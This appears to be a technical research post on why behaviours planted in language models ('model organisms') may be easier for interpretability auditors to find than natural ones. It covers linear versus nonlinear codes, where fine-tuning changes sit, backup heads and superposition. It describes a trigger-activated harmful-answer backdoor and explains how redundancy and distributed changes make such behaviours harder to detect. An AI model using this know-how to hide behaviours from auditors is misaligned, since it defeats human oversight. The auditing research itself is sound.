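Texts with $y=+1$ are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and texts with $y=-1$ are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both class averages are zero, and a probe fitted by logistic regression or least squares gets zero weights and performs at chance. A line chosen to maximize accuracy can classify three of the four corners correctly, but not all four. Yet the label can be recovered exactly from the activation, because the product of the two coordinates is $s^2y=y$.

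A head that multiplies the two coordinates would leave this code in place. The direction that raises its score for the correct label is $y$ times the gradient of $h_1h_2$, which works out as

$$y\,(h_2,\,h_1)=y\,(s\,y,\;s)=(s,\;s\,y)=h.$$

Each corner moves straight outwards from the origin. The code grows, but the class averages stay at zero, and a linear probe remains at chance no matter how long training continues.

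Training through a linear head would have to change the code. Suppose the head reads the first coordinate and, for simplicity, that training moves every activation the same distance $a$ along that coordinate, in the direction given by the sign of $y$. The activations become $(s+ay,\;sy)$. Once $a$ exceeds 1, the first coordinate is positive for every text with $y=+1$ and negative for all the others, so the head classifies every text correctly.

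The concept can still look quite different from one context to another. Among texts with $s=+1$, the vector from the average negative example to the average positive one is $(2a,2)$. Among texts with $s=-1$ it is $(2a,-2)$. The cosine between the two vectors is

$$\frac{a^2-1}{a^2+1}.$$

This is $-1$ in the original code. It rises to about 0.1 when $a=1.1$, where the head already makes no mistakes, and to 0.6 when $a=2$. A linear head therefore guarantees that one direction works for all the texts it was trained on, but an auditor who fits a probe on only one kind of text may find a different direction.

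Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, call this cosine "abstraction" and show that it largely determines how well a probe transfers. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, their formula gives the probe an error in the new context of 2% at a cosine of 1, 12% at 0.6 and 42% at 0.1.

They also solve for the cosine during training in a simplified linear network. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of the interaction between concept and context in the inputs, divided by the strength of the concept itself, and let $\nu_y$ be the same ratio for the training targets. At the end of training the cosine is

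$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

A clean two-valued label has $\nu_y=0$, so the cosine reaches 1 regardless of the inputs. With next-token prediction, $\nu_y$ need not be small, because the target is a sample from a distribution over words. If both ratios are 0.5, the cosine ends at one third. This difference is the best theoretical support for the idea that planting a concept through labels makes it more linear than learning it from text would.

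The result weakens once the network has nonlinear units. With ReLU units, the cosine before the nonlinearity depends more on the inputs than on the targets. Clean labels produce a cosine of 1 only if $\nu_x\le 1$, and the cosine approaches $-1$ as $\nu_x$ grows. The readout still works because it comes after the ReLU, which can convert the code into a form that a linear readout can use. So just one nonlinearity before the head, a concept trained with perfect labels could resemble the sign-product code. An auditor who reads a different layer from the one the head reads therefore can't rely on the concept being linear there.

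### What heads have changed in practice

In the Flappy Bird network, height, speed and angle became easier to decode linearly when Zahorodnii included them in the loss, as expected from the gradient argument. But features left out of the loss also became easier to decode. Without the linear readout, linear probes decoded them no better than from an untrained network. The network also got better at predicting its next observation. Part of the gain probably came from the network learning more about the game, and linear probes alone can't distinguish that from a change in how it stored information it already had.

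Koh and colleagues compared their bottleneck models with linear probes on ordinary networks trained for the same task. For the X-rays, the average error in the concept values was 0.53 with the bottleneck and 0.68 with the probe. In a second task, identifying birds from photographs, the error rate for attributes such as wing colour was about 3% with the bottleneck and 9% with the probe.

The ordinary X-ray network may have discarded clinical details it didn't need, but that explanation is less convincing for the birds. All birds of a species were given the same attribute labels, so the species determines the labels. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, fewer than any of the bottleneck models. Even if each wrong species differed from the right one on half of the attributes, looking up the attributes of the predicted species would give an error just under 9%, and species that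 a network confuses surely share more than half their attributes. The ordinary network therefore contained information about the attributes that the linear probe missed. This is good evidence that training on a concept can put it into a more linear form, although a poorly fitted probe could also account for some of the difference.

### Why text is different

At the output layer, each token $v$ has its own vector $u_v$, and the model's score for that token is $h\cdot u_v$. If $p_v$ is the probability the model assigns to it, the gradient of the loss on the last activation is

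$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}=\sum_v p_v\,u_v-u_{\text{target}}.$$

A model trained to flatter its users learns from thousands of different words, and each one pulls the activation towards a different vector instead of a single $w$. The loss doesn't require the model to represent flattery as a direction.

The exception is a behaviour that comes down to a choice between two fixed tokens. If the model must answer "yes" or "no" and gives other tokens almost no probability, the gradient reduces to

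$$(p_{\text{yes}}-t)\,(u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}}),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the right answer is "yes". This is the gradient of a linear head. A rule planted in a model through one-word answers should therefore become linear at the last layer, whereas a habit planted through essays need not.

At a middle layer, the gradient also passes through all the later layers. Because the residual stream carries each activation forward, part of the gradient arrives almost unchanged apart from rescaling, so even text training tends somewhat to separate activations along output directions. The later layers add another component to the gradient, which varies with the text. They can also multiply features together before the output, so a sign-product code at the middle layer could still produce exactly the right words.

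Researchers can measure how much of the training gradient acts on a concept's direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trains linear probes at successive checkpoints and measures how far next-token gradients align with the subspace each probe finds. It then uses control tasks to isolate the alignment specific to the concept. Researchers planting a behaviour through text could use this measure to test whether training acts on the probe's direction as strongly as it would through an attached head.

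### Does ordinary training already make concepts linear?

Training on text may produce linear concepts, but it doesn't guarantee them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define what it means for a concept to be linear and connect one version of the definition to probing and another to steering. If gender is linear, for example, the difference between the output vectors for "king" and "queen" should be parallel to the difference for "man" and "woman". They found concepts like this in Llama 2. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the 2023 paper's method covers only two-valued concepts that show up in pairs of single tokens, which leaves out most behaviours that an auditor cares about.

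Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain why next-token prediction could have this effect. The model's log-odds for "king" against "queen" in a context with activation $h$ are

$$\log\frac{p(\text{king})}{p(\text{queen})}=h\cdot(u_{\text{king}}-u_{\text{queen}}).$$

In their model, contexts that leave the gender open give the same odds for "man" against "woman". Subtracting one equation from the other shows that

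$$h\cdot\bigl[(u_{\text{king}}-u_{\text{queen}})-(u_{\text{man}}-u_{\text{woman}})\bigr]=0$$

for every such context. If these activations span the whole space, the bracket must be zero, which makes the two differences identical.

Real odds rarely match this closely, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument. Some contexts completely determine the gender, and the model must then push the probability of the wrong word towards zero, which amounts to a hidden two-way classification. They prove for a simplified version of the problem that gradient descent gradually aligns all the difference vectors for the same concept. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen odds, the average cosine between these vectors was between 0.97 and 0.997. In Llama 2, vectors for the same concept were more aligned than vectors for different concepts, but far less than in the simulations.

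The alignment comes from the same steady growth of the margin that an attached head produces, so training also pushes natural concepts somewhat toward linearity. But the proof covers only the last activation and the output vectors, and auditors usually read middle layers.

Planted and natural concepts may differ little in linearity at the last layer. A theorem described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) implies that if two models give the same probabilities for every text, then under certain conditions linear properties of this kind hold in both or in neither. How a model acquired the behaviour would then not affect whether the concept is linear.

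### The Othello board

The board game Othello is a good test because researchers know the correct state of the board and nobody trains the model to represent it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves, then used probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes succeeded and linear ones did badly, which looked like a clear case of a naturally learned concept being represented nonlinearly.

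Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. Their linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The accuracies below are for the last layer they tested.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 74.4% |
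| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.5% |

About 46% of the squares are empty on average over a full game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%, so the first linear probe had learned almost nothing about colour.

The reason is the sign-product code. Let $s$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is, and let $y$ be the colour of a piece, with the same signs. Then $sy$ is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". The model stores $sy$ along a direction, so recovering the colour requires multiplying $sy$ by $s$. The model's task doesn't require this step. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that a move's legality depends only on which pieces belong to the player and which to the opponent.

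Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these directions. They added a direction to the activations to flip a piece, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors with this change and 2.72 without it, about as good a result as a more elaborate edit based on the nonlinear probe achieved. The board doesn't seem peculiar to this network, since Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models trained on the game all learned its layout.

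If researchers had instead planted colour in this network through a linear head, a linear probe for black and white would have worked. The same probe would have failed on the original network, even though that network encodes the board just as well. The natural concept would look less linear only because the researchers had probed for the wrong variable. Some of the apparent advantage of planted concepts may come from such mismatches.

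### Natural concepts that are not single directions

If nonlinear codes were common, nonlinear probes should often do much better than linear ones on natural concepts. In recent comparisons they mostly don't:

- *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found an average difference of less than one percentage point when probes identified the language of a text in six models.
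- On the truth of medical statements, the average gain was 0.037 in AUROC on new facts in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026).
- In three models tested by *PoolBench* (2026), concepts that were hard for linear probes were close to chance for nonlinear probes too.
- *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Nonlinear probes did better in early layers, but only about as well as they did on a plain list of the words. The advantage had gone by the tenth layer.

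These comparisons suggest that when a linear probe fails, the information is usually absent, but they can't exclude complicated codes. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe has 4,096 weights to fit, while a general quadratic probe has about 8.4 million. A small neural network needs fewer. But in a sign-product code, where the label is the product of two coordinates' signs, neither coordinate predicts the label alone, so nothing guides the network's training towards the right pair. A nonlinear probe can easily miss such a code when examples are scarce.

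Researchers have also found natural features that don't fit on one line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in separate circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding the day that comes two days after Monday.

A linear probe can identify a single day even if the days are arranged in a circle. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a probe pointing at Monday gives Monday a value of 1 and every other day at most 0.62, so it separates Monday perfectly from the rest. A linear probe would fail on a label that alternates around the circle, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday against the other days. Whether the circle is continuous is also in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took tens of thousands of web excerpts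 that end in a weekday and replaced the last word with each of the seven days in turn. The preceding text could also shift activations into the gaps between days, and keeping it fixed separates those shifts from movement around the circle.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás and Manning, 2024) describes a code that is much harder for a linear probe to read. Csordás and Manning trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks stored the tokens at different orders of magnitude, somewhat like the digits of a number, which share one number line. No linear function can recover the second digit from numbers like 0.37. The smallest networks found only this solution, but larger ones had linear representations, so the result may be weak evidence about language models with thousands of dimensions.

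*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that transformers almost certainly don't represent every feature linearly, but that a direction approximates some features well. That seems fair. Training through a linear readout can make a planted concept easier to find when the model would otherwise have represented it nonlinearly, but the model would probably have represented many concepts linearly anyway. And since researchers plant most behaviours through text, few model organisms are trained with a linear head that reads out the concept directly.

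### One concept, three heads

To settle this question, researchers could plant the same concept in copies of one model, using three kinds of head attached to the same middle layer. They would train each copy until its head reached the same accuracy on new texts.

- A linear head forces some direction to carry the concept.
- A purely quadratic head, which computes $h^\top Ah$ on activations with the average subtracted, can't read a concept stored as $+u$ or $-u$, since both give $u^\top Au$. It forces the network to use something else. Without the subtraction, the quadratic head could combine the average activation with $u$ and read a linear code after all.
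- A multilayer head can read either kind of code, so it shows which one the network adopts when it has the choice.

Researchers would then remove the heads and fit new linear and nonlinear probes at every layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) provides a suitable measure,

$$\text{Gap}_\ell=\text{Sel}^{\text{nonlinear}}_\ell-\text{Sel}^{\text{linear}}_\ell,$$

where $\text{Sel}_\ell$ is a probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels, a correction for what the probe could simply memorise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows why accuracy on the training examples won't do: with few images and many dimensions, linear probes separated all 148 concepts perfectly.

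The "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) would be less suitable for testing linearity because it compares a nonlinear correction with the model's own output layer. A concept stored along a direction that the output layer doesn't use would produce a large gap even if an ordinary linear probe could read it perfectly.

If linear heads make concepts linear, the gap should be small in the model trained with a linear head and large in the one trained with a quadratic head. We can use the model trained with a multilayer head to test whether this explains why planted concepts are easy to find. If its gap is large, the network doesn't store the concept linearly by default, so a linear head makes the planted concept easier to find. If its gap is as small as with the linear head, the network would have stored the concept linearly anyway, and the explanation fails for that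 concept.

The comparison also needs concepts that nobody trained the model to represent, with several possible labels for each. Otherwise researchers could repeat the Othello mistake and call a concept nonlinear because they labelled it in terms the model doesn't use. A fourth copy, trained to show the concept only through text, would show which of the three heads ordinary model organisms most resemble.

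## Where fine-tuned changes sit in the network

Planted behaviours could also be easier to find because fine-tuning alters only a small part of the network, provided that natural behaviours are more spread out. But the location of a behaviour can mean several things:

- where training changed the weights
- where the network computes the behaviour, meaning the components (attention heads, MLP blocks or whole layers) whose outputs have to change for the behaviour to change
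- where a tool can read the behaviour from the activations

Studies of fine-tuning often measure one of these and get cited for another.

### One changed layer, many working layers

Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 5 of a network. When a text contains a trigger, that layer now adds a vector to the residual stream, which turns a switch $s$ from 0 to 1. The next ten layers keep their old weights but already respond to the switch, and each adds 1 to the score of a harmful answer:

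$$\text{score}=s\,(c_6+c_7+\dots+c_{15}),\qquad c_i=1.$$

The model gives the harmful answer if the score is above 4. Comparing the weights before and after training identifies layer 5, and restoring that layer's old weights stops the behaviour. Disabling any one of the ten later layers leaves a score of 9, so an auditor would have to disable six of them to stop the harmful answer. A probe can read the switch at layer 5 and at every later layer that carries it.

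The weights changed in one layer, but the computation takes eleven layers, and the behaviour can be read through most of the network. The single-layer adapters that Wang, Engels and colleagues trained probably work roughly like this, since one fixed vector could replace most of them. However, the shortcut to layer 5 requires the original weights.

### Transplanting a few thousand weights

The best evidence for localized fine-tuning dates from 2020 to 2024 and comes from models that are small by current standards. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for a small set of weights that carries a fine-tuned skill. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 13 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and then built a hybrid model with weights

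$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{original}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ has one entry for each weight, either 0 or 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The hybrid uses the fine-tuned weight where $\gamma$ is 1 and the original weight where $\gamma$ is 0. The researchers started from the weights that had changed most in training and adjusted $\gamma$ to improve the hybrid's performance on the task.

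Copying fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights, or 0.01% of the model, into the pretrained model preserved most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With the larger training sets, average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on sentence-pair tasks. Copying the same number of weights, chosen only for how far they had moved during fine-tuning, worked much worse. An auditor who looks for the biggest weight changes may therefore miss the weights that matter most for the task.

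It is doubtful how much this finding applies to model organisms. A few thousand weights can be scattered over every layer, so a sparse set is not necessarily confined to one part of the network. The result also depended on the optimiser. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain gradient descent, and no sparse set worked well when they switched to AdamW, a close relative of the Adam optimiser that most fine-tuning uses. Sparse sets worked again when they added a small penalty on the total distance the weights moved.

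Some weights can carry a skill even though ordinary training makes little use of them for it. Training only a model's bias terms, about 0.1% of its weights, gives nearly the accuracy of full fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted the biases from a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, little of the skill transferred.

### A thin wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found changes that come closer to having a place. In their main experiment, a small transformer learned to count letters in strings, nearly always the letter *a*, and they then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model could then get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one. If $f(x)$ is the old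 count, it only has to learn

$$g(f(x))=f(x)+1.$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. They looked for it by removing the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the model count *a*'s again, and accuracy on the new task fell accordingly. Linear probes could still recover the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's activations.

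They checked the idea on models that write children's stories, which they had fine-tuned to stop including plot twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, between 44% and 88% of the stories had one, depending on how the researchers had removed them. A control model that had never seen twists reached 31%. (Some of the models had never fully stopped, so part of the difference was there from the start.)

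A planted behaviour that takes this form should be easy to remove for anyone who finds the right neurons, but finding them is harder. Jain and colleagues searched with examples of the old task, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know which old ability the wrapper covers. A small correction was also enough for Jain and colleagues' data because the two counts had a fixed relation. When they removed that relation and raised the learning rate, the attention patterns of the underlying counting mechanism changed too. Training seems to produce wrappers when an existing ability is already nearly right, which is true of many planted quirks but presumably also of much of ordinary post-training.

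### Upper layers and the layer a tool reads

The idea that fine-tuning mostly affects the top of a network goes back to studies of BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, took the activations of 5,000 tokens at each layer and computed the cosine similarity of every pair, once in the original model and once in the fine-tuned one. They correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the layer still arranges the tokens the same way.

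The location of the changes depended on the task. For a model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. A question-answering model stayed close to the original through layer 7, while a model trained to work out the grammatical structure of sentences departed from the original as early as layers 4 and 5.

The researchers also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning to see how many layers needed to change. Two trainable layers were enough for the sentence-pair task, while question answering got noticeably worse with three or fewer. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) also finds that higher layers change more than lower ones, but describes even the changes in higher layers as slight.

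Changes in the late layers can't explain why auditing tools do so well on model organisms. Minder and colleagues measured activation differences at the middle layer, where changes confined to later layers would not have shown up, so what those models learned had affected the first half of the network. If planted behaviours did sit in the late layers, they would be harder to detect with tools that read the middle layer.

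Merchant and colleagues also found that the activations changed much more on text like the fine-tuning data than on Wikipedia sentences. To find the changes in one of these BERT models, an auditor would need to choose the right texts as well as the right layer, whereas an auditor can often identify the subject of a narrowly trained model organism's fine-tuning using unrelated text.

### Strengthening a circuit that already exists

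A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied one that keeps track of objects. The model reads that the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q and so on for seven boxes, and then has to complete "Box F contains the". Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic do this better than the original, although nobody trained them on this task. The improvement is therefore an unplanned effect of fine-tuning, and researchers have the model as it was before the improvement.

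To find the circuit in the original model, the researchers paired each prompt with a version that had random boxes and objects. They ran the model on the original prompt, but replaced what one component sent to another with the values from the random version, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. This gave a circuit of 72 attention heads, which they tested by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average.

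| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The original circuit evidently survives fine-tuning and works better afterwards, which supports the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. But fine-tuning also spread the mechanism across more of the network. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

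Prakash and colleagues then copied the outputs of particular heads from the arithmetic models into the original model while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer raised the original model to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned ones. Copying those of the heads that pass on the position of the right box also helped a lot. The heads that fetch the answer act last, so their outputs include any improvement made by earlier heads, and the first result doesn't show that fine-tuning improved those heads themselves. Patching activations shows where an improvement passes through, which may be far from the weights that changed.

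### Even weight changes with uneven effects

Zheng and colleagues found quite a different pattern when they compared their leniently and strictly rewarded 32-billion-parameter code models. Layers 2 to 63 (counting from 0) each had close to 1.56% of the squared weight difference, which is the share each layer would have if the difference were spread evenly over all 64. Only the first two layers had clearly less.

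To find which layers mattered, Zheng and colleagues built mixed models that took some layers from the lenient model and the rest from the strict one. Swapping the first or last 16 layers made almost no difference. Swapping layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, produced about half of the change in how often programs exceeded the time limit, and swapping layers 16 to 47 produced all of it. Most of the effect therefore came from the middle layers even though every layer had changed, unlike in the switch example, where a change in one layer had effects in many.

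Some of the even spread may be noise. Two training runs drift apart in every layer even if their rewards are identical, and the squared difference includes this drift. Comparing two runs with the same reward but different random seeds would show how much drift to discount. The squared difference also leaves out changes that both runs share, so it doesn't show where reinforcement learning as a whole changes the network.

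Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, point to earlier layers. They restored the original singular directions in the first quarter of a fine-tuned model's layers and recovered 70 to 80% of its performance on a card game with altered rules. The preprint still contains its authors' notes to themselves, so I would not rely much on the figure. At most, the result suggests that the layers that matter depend on the task, as they did for BERT.

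### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured how many weights fine-tuning changed in publicly released models, ignoring changes of up to 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, which in the paper includes DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. Planting a representation through documents or example conversations is supervised training, so it would change the large majority of weights if researchers trained the whole model.

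The few weights that changed were spread throughout the network. Nearly every matrix had about the same proportion of them, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed, and the updates were close to full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models while allowing only those weights to change. Every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the original run, so training only the selected weights was enough to reproduce the full effect of training.

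Much of the sparsity appears to come from rounding. Researchers usually store these models in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears when the weight is stored. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. An Adam step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.000001 it would take around 80 steps in the same direction to produce a visible change. The gradients are dense, and the paper cites earlier work in which training entirely in 32-bit precision removed the sparsity.

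Rounding may not be the full explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that it amplifies a real bias toward updating some weights over others, because the visible updates fall on the matrices' principal weights less often than chance would predict. Updates are also not spread evenly across layers in every model. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that most updates in its 7-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning models fell in the middle layers. In both cases, the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how hard a behaviour is to find, since a model could have 90% of its weights unchanged and still have some change in every matrix an auditor might inspect.

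### Backup heads in a natural circuit

Localization makes planted behaviours easier to find only if natural ones are more spread out. The best-studied example of a natural behaviour comes from GPT-2 small, in a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads in several groups. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

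When the researchers removed all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little while the name movers were working, began to copy the name in their place. The researchers identified eight of these heads, which they call backup name movers.

The arithmetic of such a test is simple. If a component contributes $d$ to the output, and the rest of the network makes up $r$ when it is gone, then removing it lowers the output by

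$$d-r.$$

Suppose the three name movers supply a lead of 3, and the backups supply 2.85 once the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers then lowers the lead by only 0.15, although they had been supplying all of it. The importance of the ten layers in the switch example is hard to see for a different reason. The layers don't compensate for one another, but together they add more than the behaviour needs.

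Redundancy makes a search much more expensive. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing them one at a time takes 144 experiments, but testing every group of three takes 487,344, and even the right group of three would show little here. One remedy is to measure each head after removing others that might cover for it. Prakash and colleagues did this with their box-tracking circuit. For a circuit $C$ with accuracy $F(C)$, they removed a set of heads $K$ and scored head $v$ by

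$$\frac{F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))}{F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))}.$$

They discarded heads that scored below 1%, which reduced the circuit from 90 heads to 72.

A mechanism that a short fine-tuning run builds from scratch might have no backups, in which case removing the right component would stop the behaviour. But if fine-tuning only switches on computation that the model learned in pre-training, the planted behaviour has the same redundancy as that computation. Removing the switch might still stop the behaviour, which is plausible for triggers and narrow quirks. However, the growth from 72 to 175 heads in the arithmetic models suggests that fine-tuning can also add redundancy.

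### Circuits fixed by construction

Researchers can build test networks with Tracr, a tool that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2023 to translate a program directly into transformer weights. Jain and colleagues used it to build a model that counts one letter, and every token in that model attends only to that letter. Each component of a Tracr model does what the program requires, and no other component can take over its function unless the program includes a backup.

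Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. To make more realistic networks, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained those in *InterpBench* by gradient descent, but forced them to follow a known circuit. Training runs the network on two inputs and replaces one component's output in the first run with its output from the second. The final output must then match what the intended program would give after the same replacement, or stay unchanged if the component is outside the circuit.

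That last requirement stops components outside the known circuit from acting as backups for it. This makes the answer key reliable, but it also removes one of the main difficulties of natural circuits. Good results on these networks show that a circuit-finding method can find clean circuits. Gupta and colleagues also trained a network on the indirect-object task with Mary and John, so researchers could run the same method on that network and on GPT-2 small. The two networks differ in more than redundancy, but a large gap in performance would at least show how much the constraints help.

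### Localization chosen by the experimenter

In many model organisms, the researchers decide where the weights can change. If they put an adapter on one layer, the weight difference will be in that layer whatever the behaviour is. The single-layer adapters of Wang, Engels and colleagues therefore can't show that unrestricted training would concentrate the change in one layer. Similarly, freezing most of BERT shows that training two layers of the original model is enough to learn the sentence-pair task, but not that unrestricted training would concentrate the change in those layers.

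Restricting an adapter to one layer can make a planted behaviour easier or harder to find. Someone with the original weights can see at once which layer changed, but someone who reads activations at layer 40 will find nothing if the adapter is on layer 45. Natural behaviours from pre-training aren't restricted this way, so a model organism with a single-layer adapter represents them poorly in this respect, even if later layers compute the behaviour in much the same way.

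### Counting components at equal strength

Researchers could test the explanation by planting one behaviour in copies of a 32-layer model and varying which layers may change. One copy would have a rank-64 adapter on a single layer, another a rank-16 adapter on each of four layers, and a third a rank-2 adapter on all 32. All three copies would have the same number of trainable weights if the adapters cover the same kinds of matrix. Researchers would train the copies until all three showed the behaviour equally often. Repeating the single-layer version at several depths would separate the effect of concentrating the change in one layer from the effect of that layer's position.

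The next step is to measure how concentrated the behaviour really is. Let $B(S)$ be how often the original model shows the behaviour after researchers transplant the fine-tuned weights of a set of components $S$ into it. Then

$$k=\min\{|S| : B(S)\ge \tfrac12 B_{\text{full}}\}$$

is the smallest number of components that restores half of the behaviour's full strength. With one attention block and one MLP block per layer, there are 64 components and far too many sets to try. Adding the most useful component at each step gives an upper limit on $k$, and random sets of the same size provide a baseline.

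Transplanting weights would find only the changed layer in the switch example, so the researchers should also count how many components they have to disable in the fine-tuned model to halve the behaviour. They would disable components by copying in activations from the original model, and do this in groups to expose backup components.

If planted behaviours are easy to find because the weight change is localized, auditors should do worse as these numbers rise, even though the behaviour is equally strong. The effect should be largest for auditors who search one component at a time. If auditors find the behaviour just as easily in the copy with adapters on all 32 layers, localization isn't helping them.

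Comparing planted with natural behaviours is harder, because a behaviour learned in pre-training has no earlier model to transplant from. Researchers can still disable components by replacing their outputs with averages, as Prakash and colleagues did. The explanation predicts that breaking a planted behaviour will require disabling fewer components than breaking a natural one of equal strength. If both require about the same number, something else must make planted behaviours easier to find.

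## Feature importance, sparsity and interference

A planted concept could also be easy to find because it is mostly unaffected by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so its direction overlaps little with those of other features. The theory behind this idea comes from toy networks, which are small enough for researchers to work out which features are represented.

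### Which features get a dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress $n$ features into $m<n$ dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the vector that feature $i$ adds to the activation. The loss weights each feature's error by its importance $I_i$:

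$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2.$$

Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature $i$ is

$$w_i\cdot h=\lVert w_i\rVert^2x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j.$$

The second term is the interference. When the feature is absent, the ReLU removes negative interference. A negative bias also removes small positive interference.

Without the ReLU, the network kept the $m$ most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were active most of the time. When features were sparse, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A feature could get its own dimension, share one or be dropped, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

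Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through two equally important features in one dimension. Their example extends easily to a planted feature and a natural one. Suppose each has size 1 when active, they are active independently with probabilities $p_P$ and $p_N$, and the planted one is $V$ times as important. Dropping the natural feature costs $p_N$ on average. The alternative is to store the two in opposite directions, with $W=[1,-1]$. The ReLU then reads each correctly unless both are active, in which case they cancel and the network misses both. This costs $(V+1)\,p_P\,p_N$, so sharing is better only if

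$$(V+1)\,p_P<1.$$

The natural feature's frequency cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether sharing is worthwhile. If the planted feature appears in half of the training texts, sharing stops being worthwhile once the planted feature is more important than the natural one, but if it appears in one text in a thousand, it has to be more than 999 times as important.

Varied text contains mostly rare features, so a model trained on it should have many features that share dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows that with many rare, independent features, the best representation always involves some sharing. Adding one more feature opposite an existing one brings a benefit proportional to how often features are active, while the interference it adds is proportional to the square of that frequency, which is much smaller when features are rare.

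### Capacity as a budget

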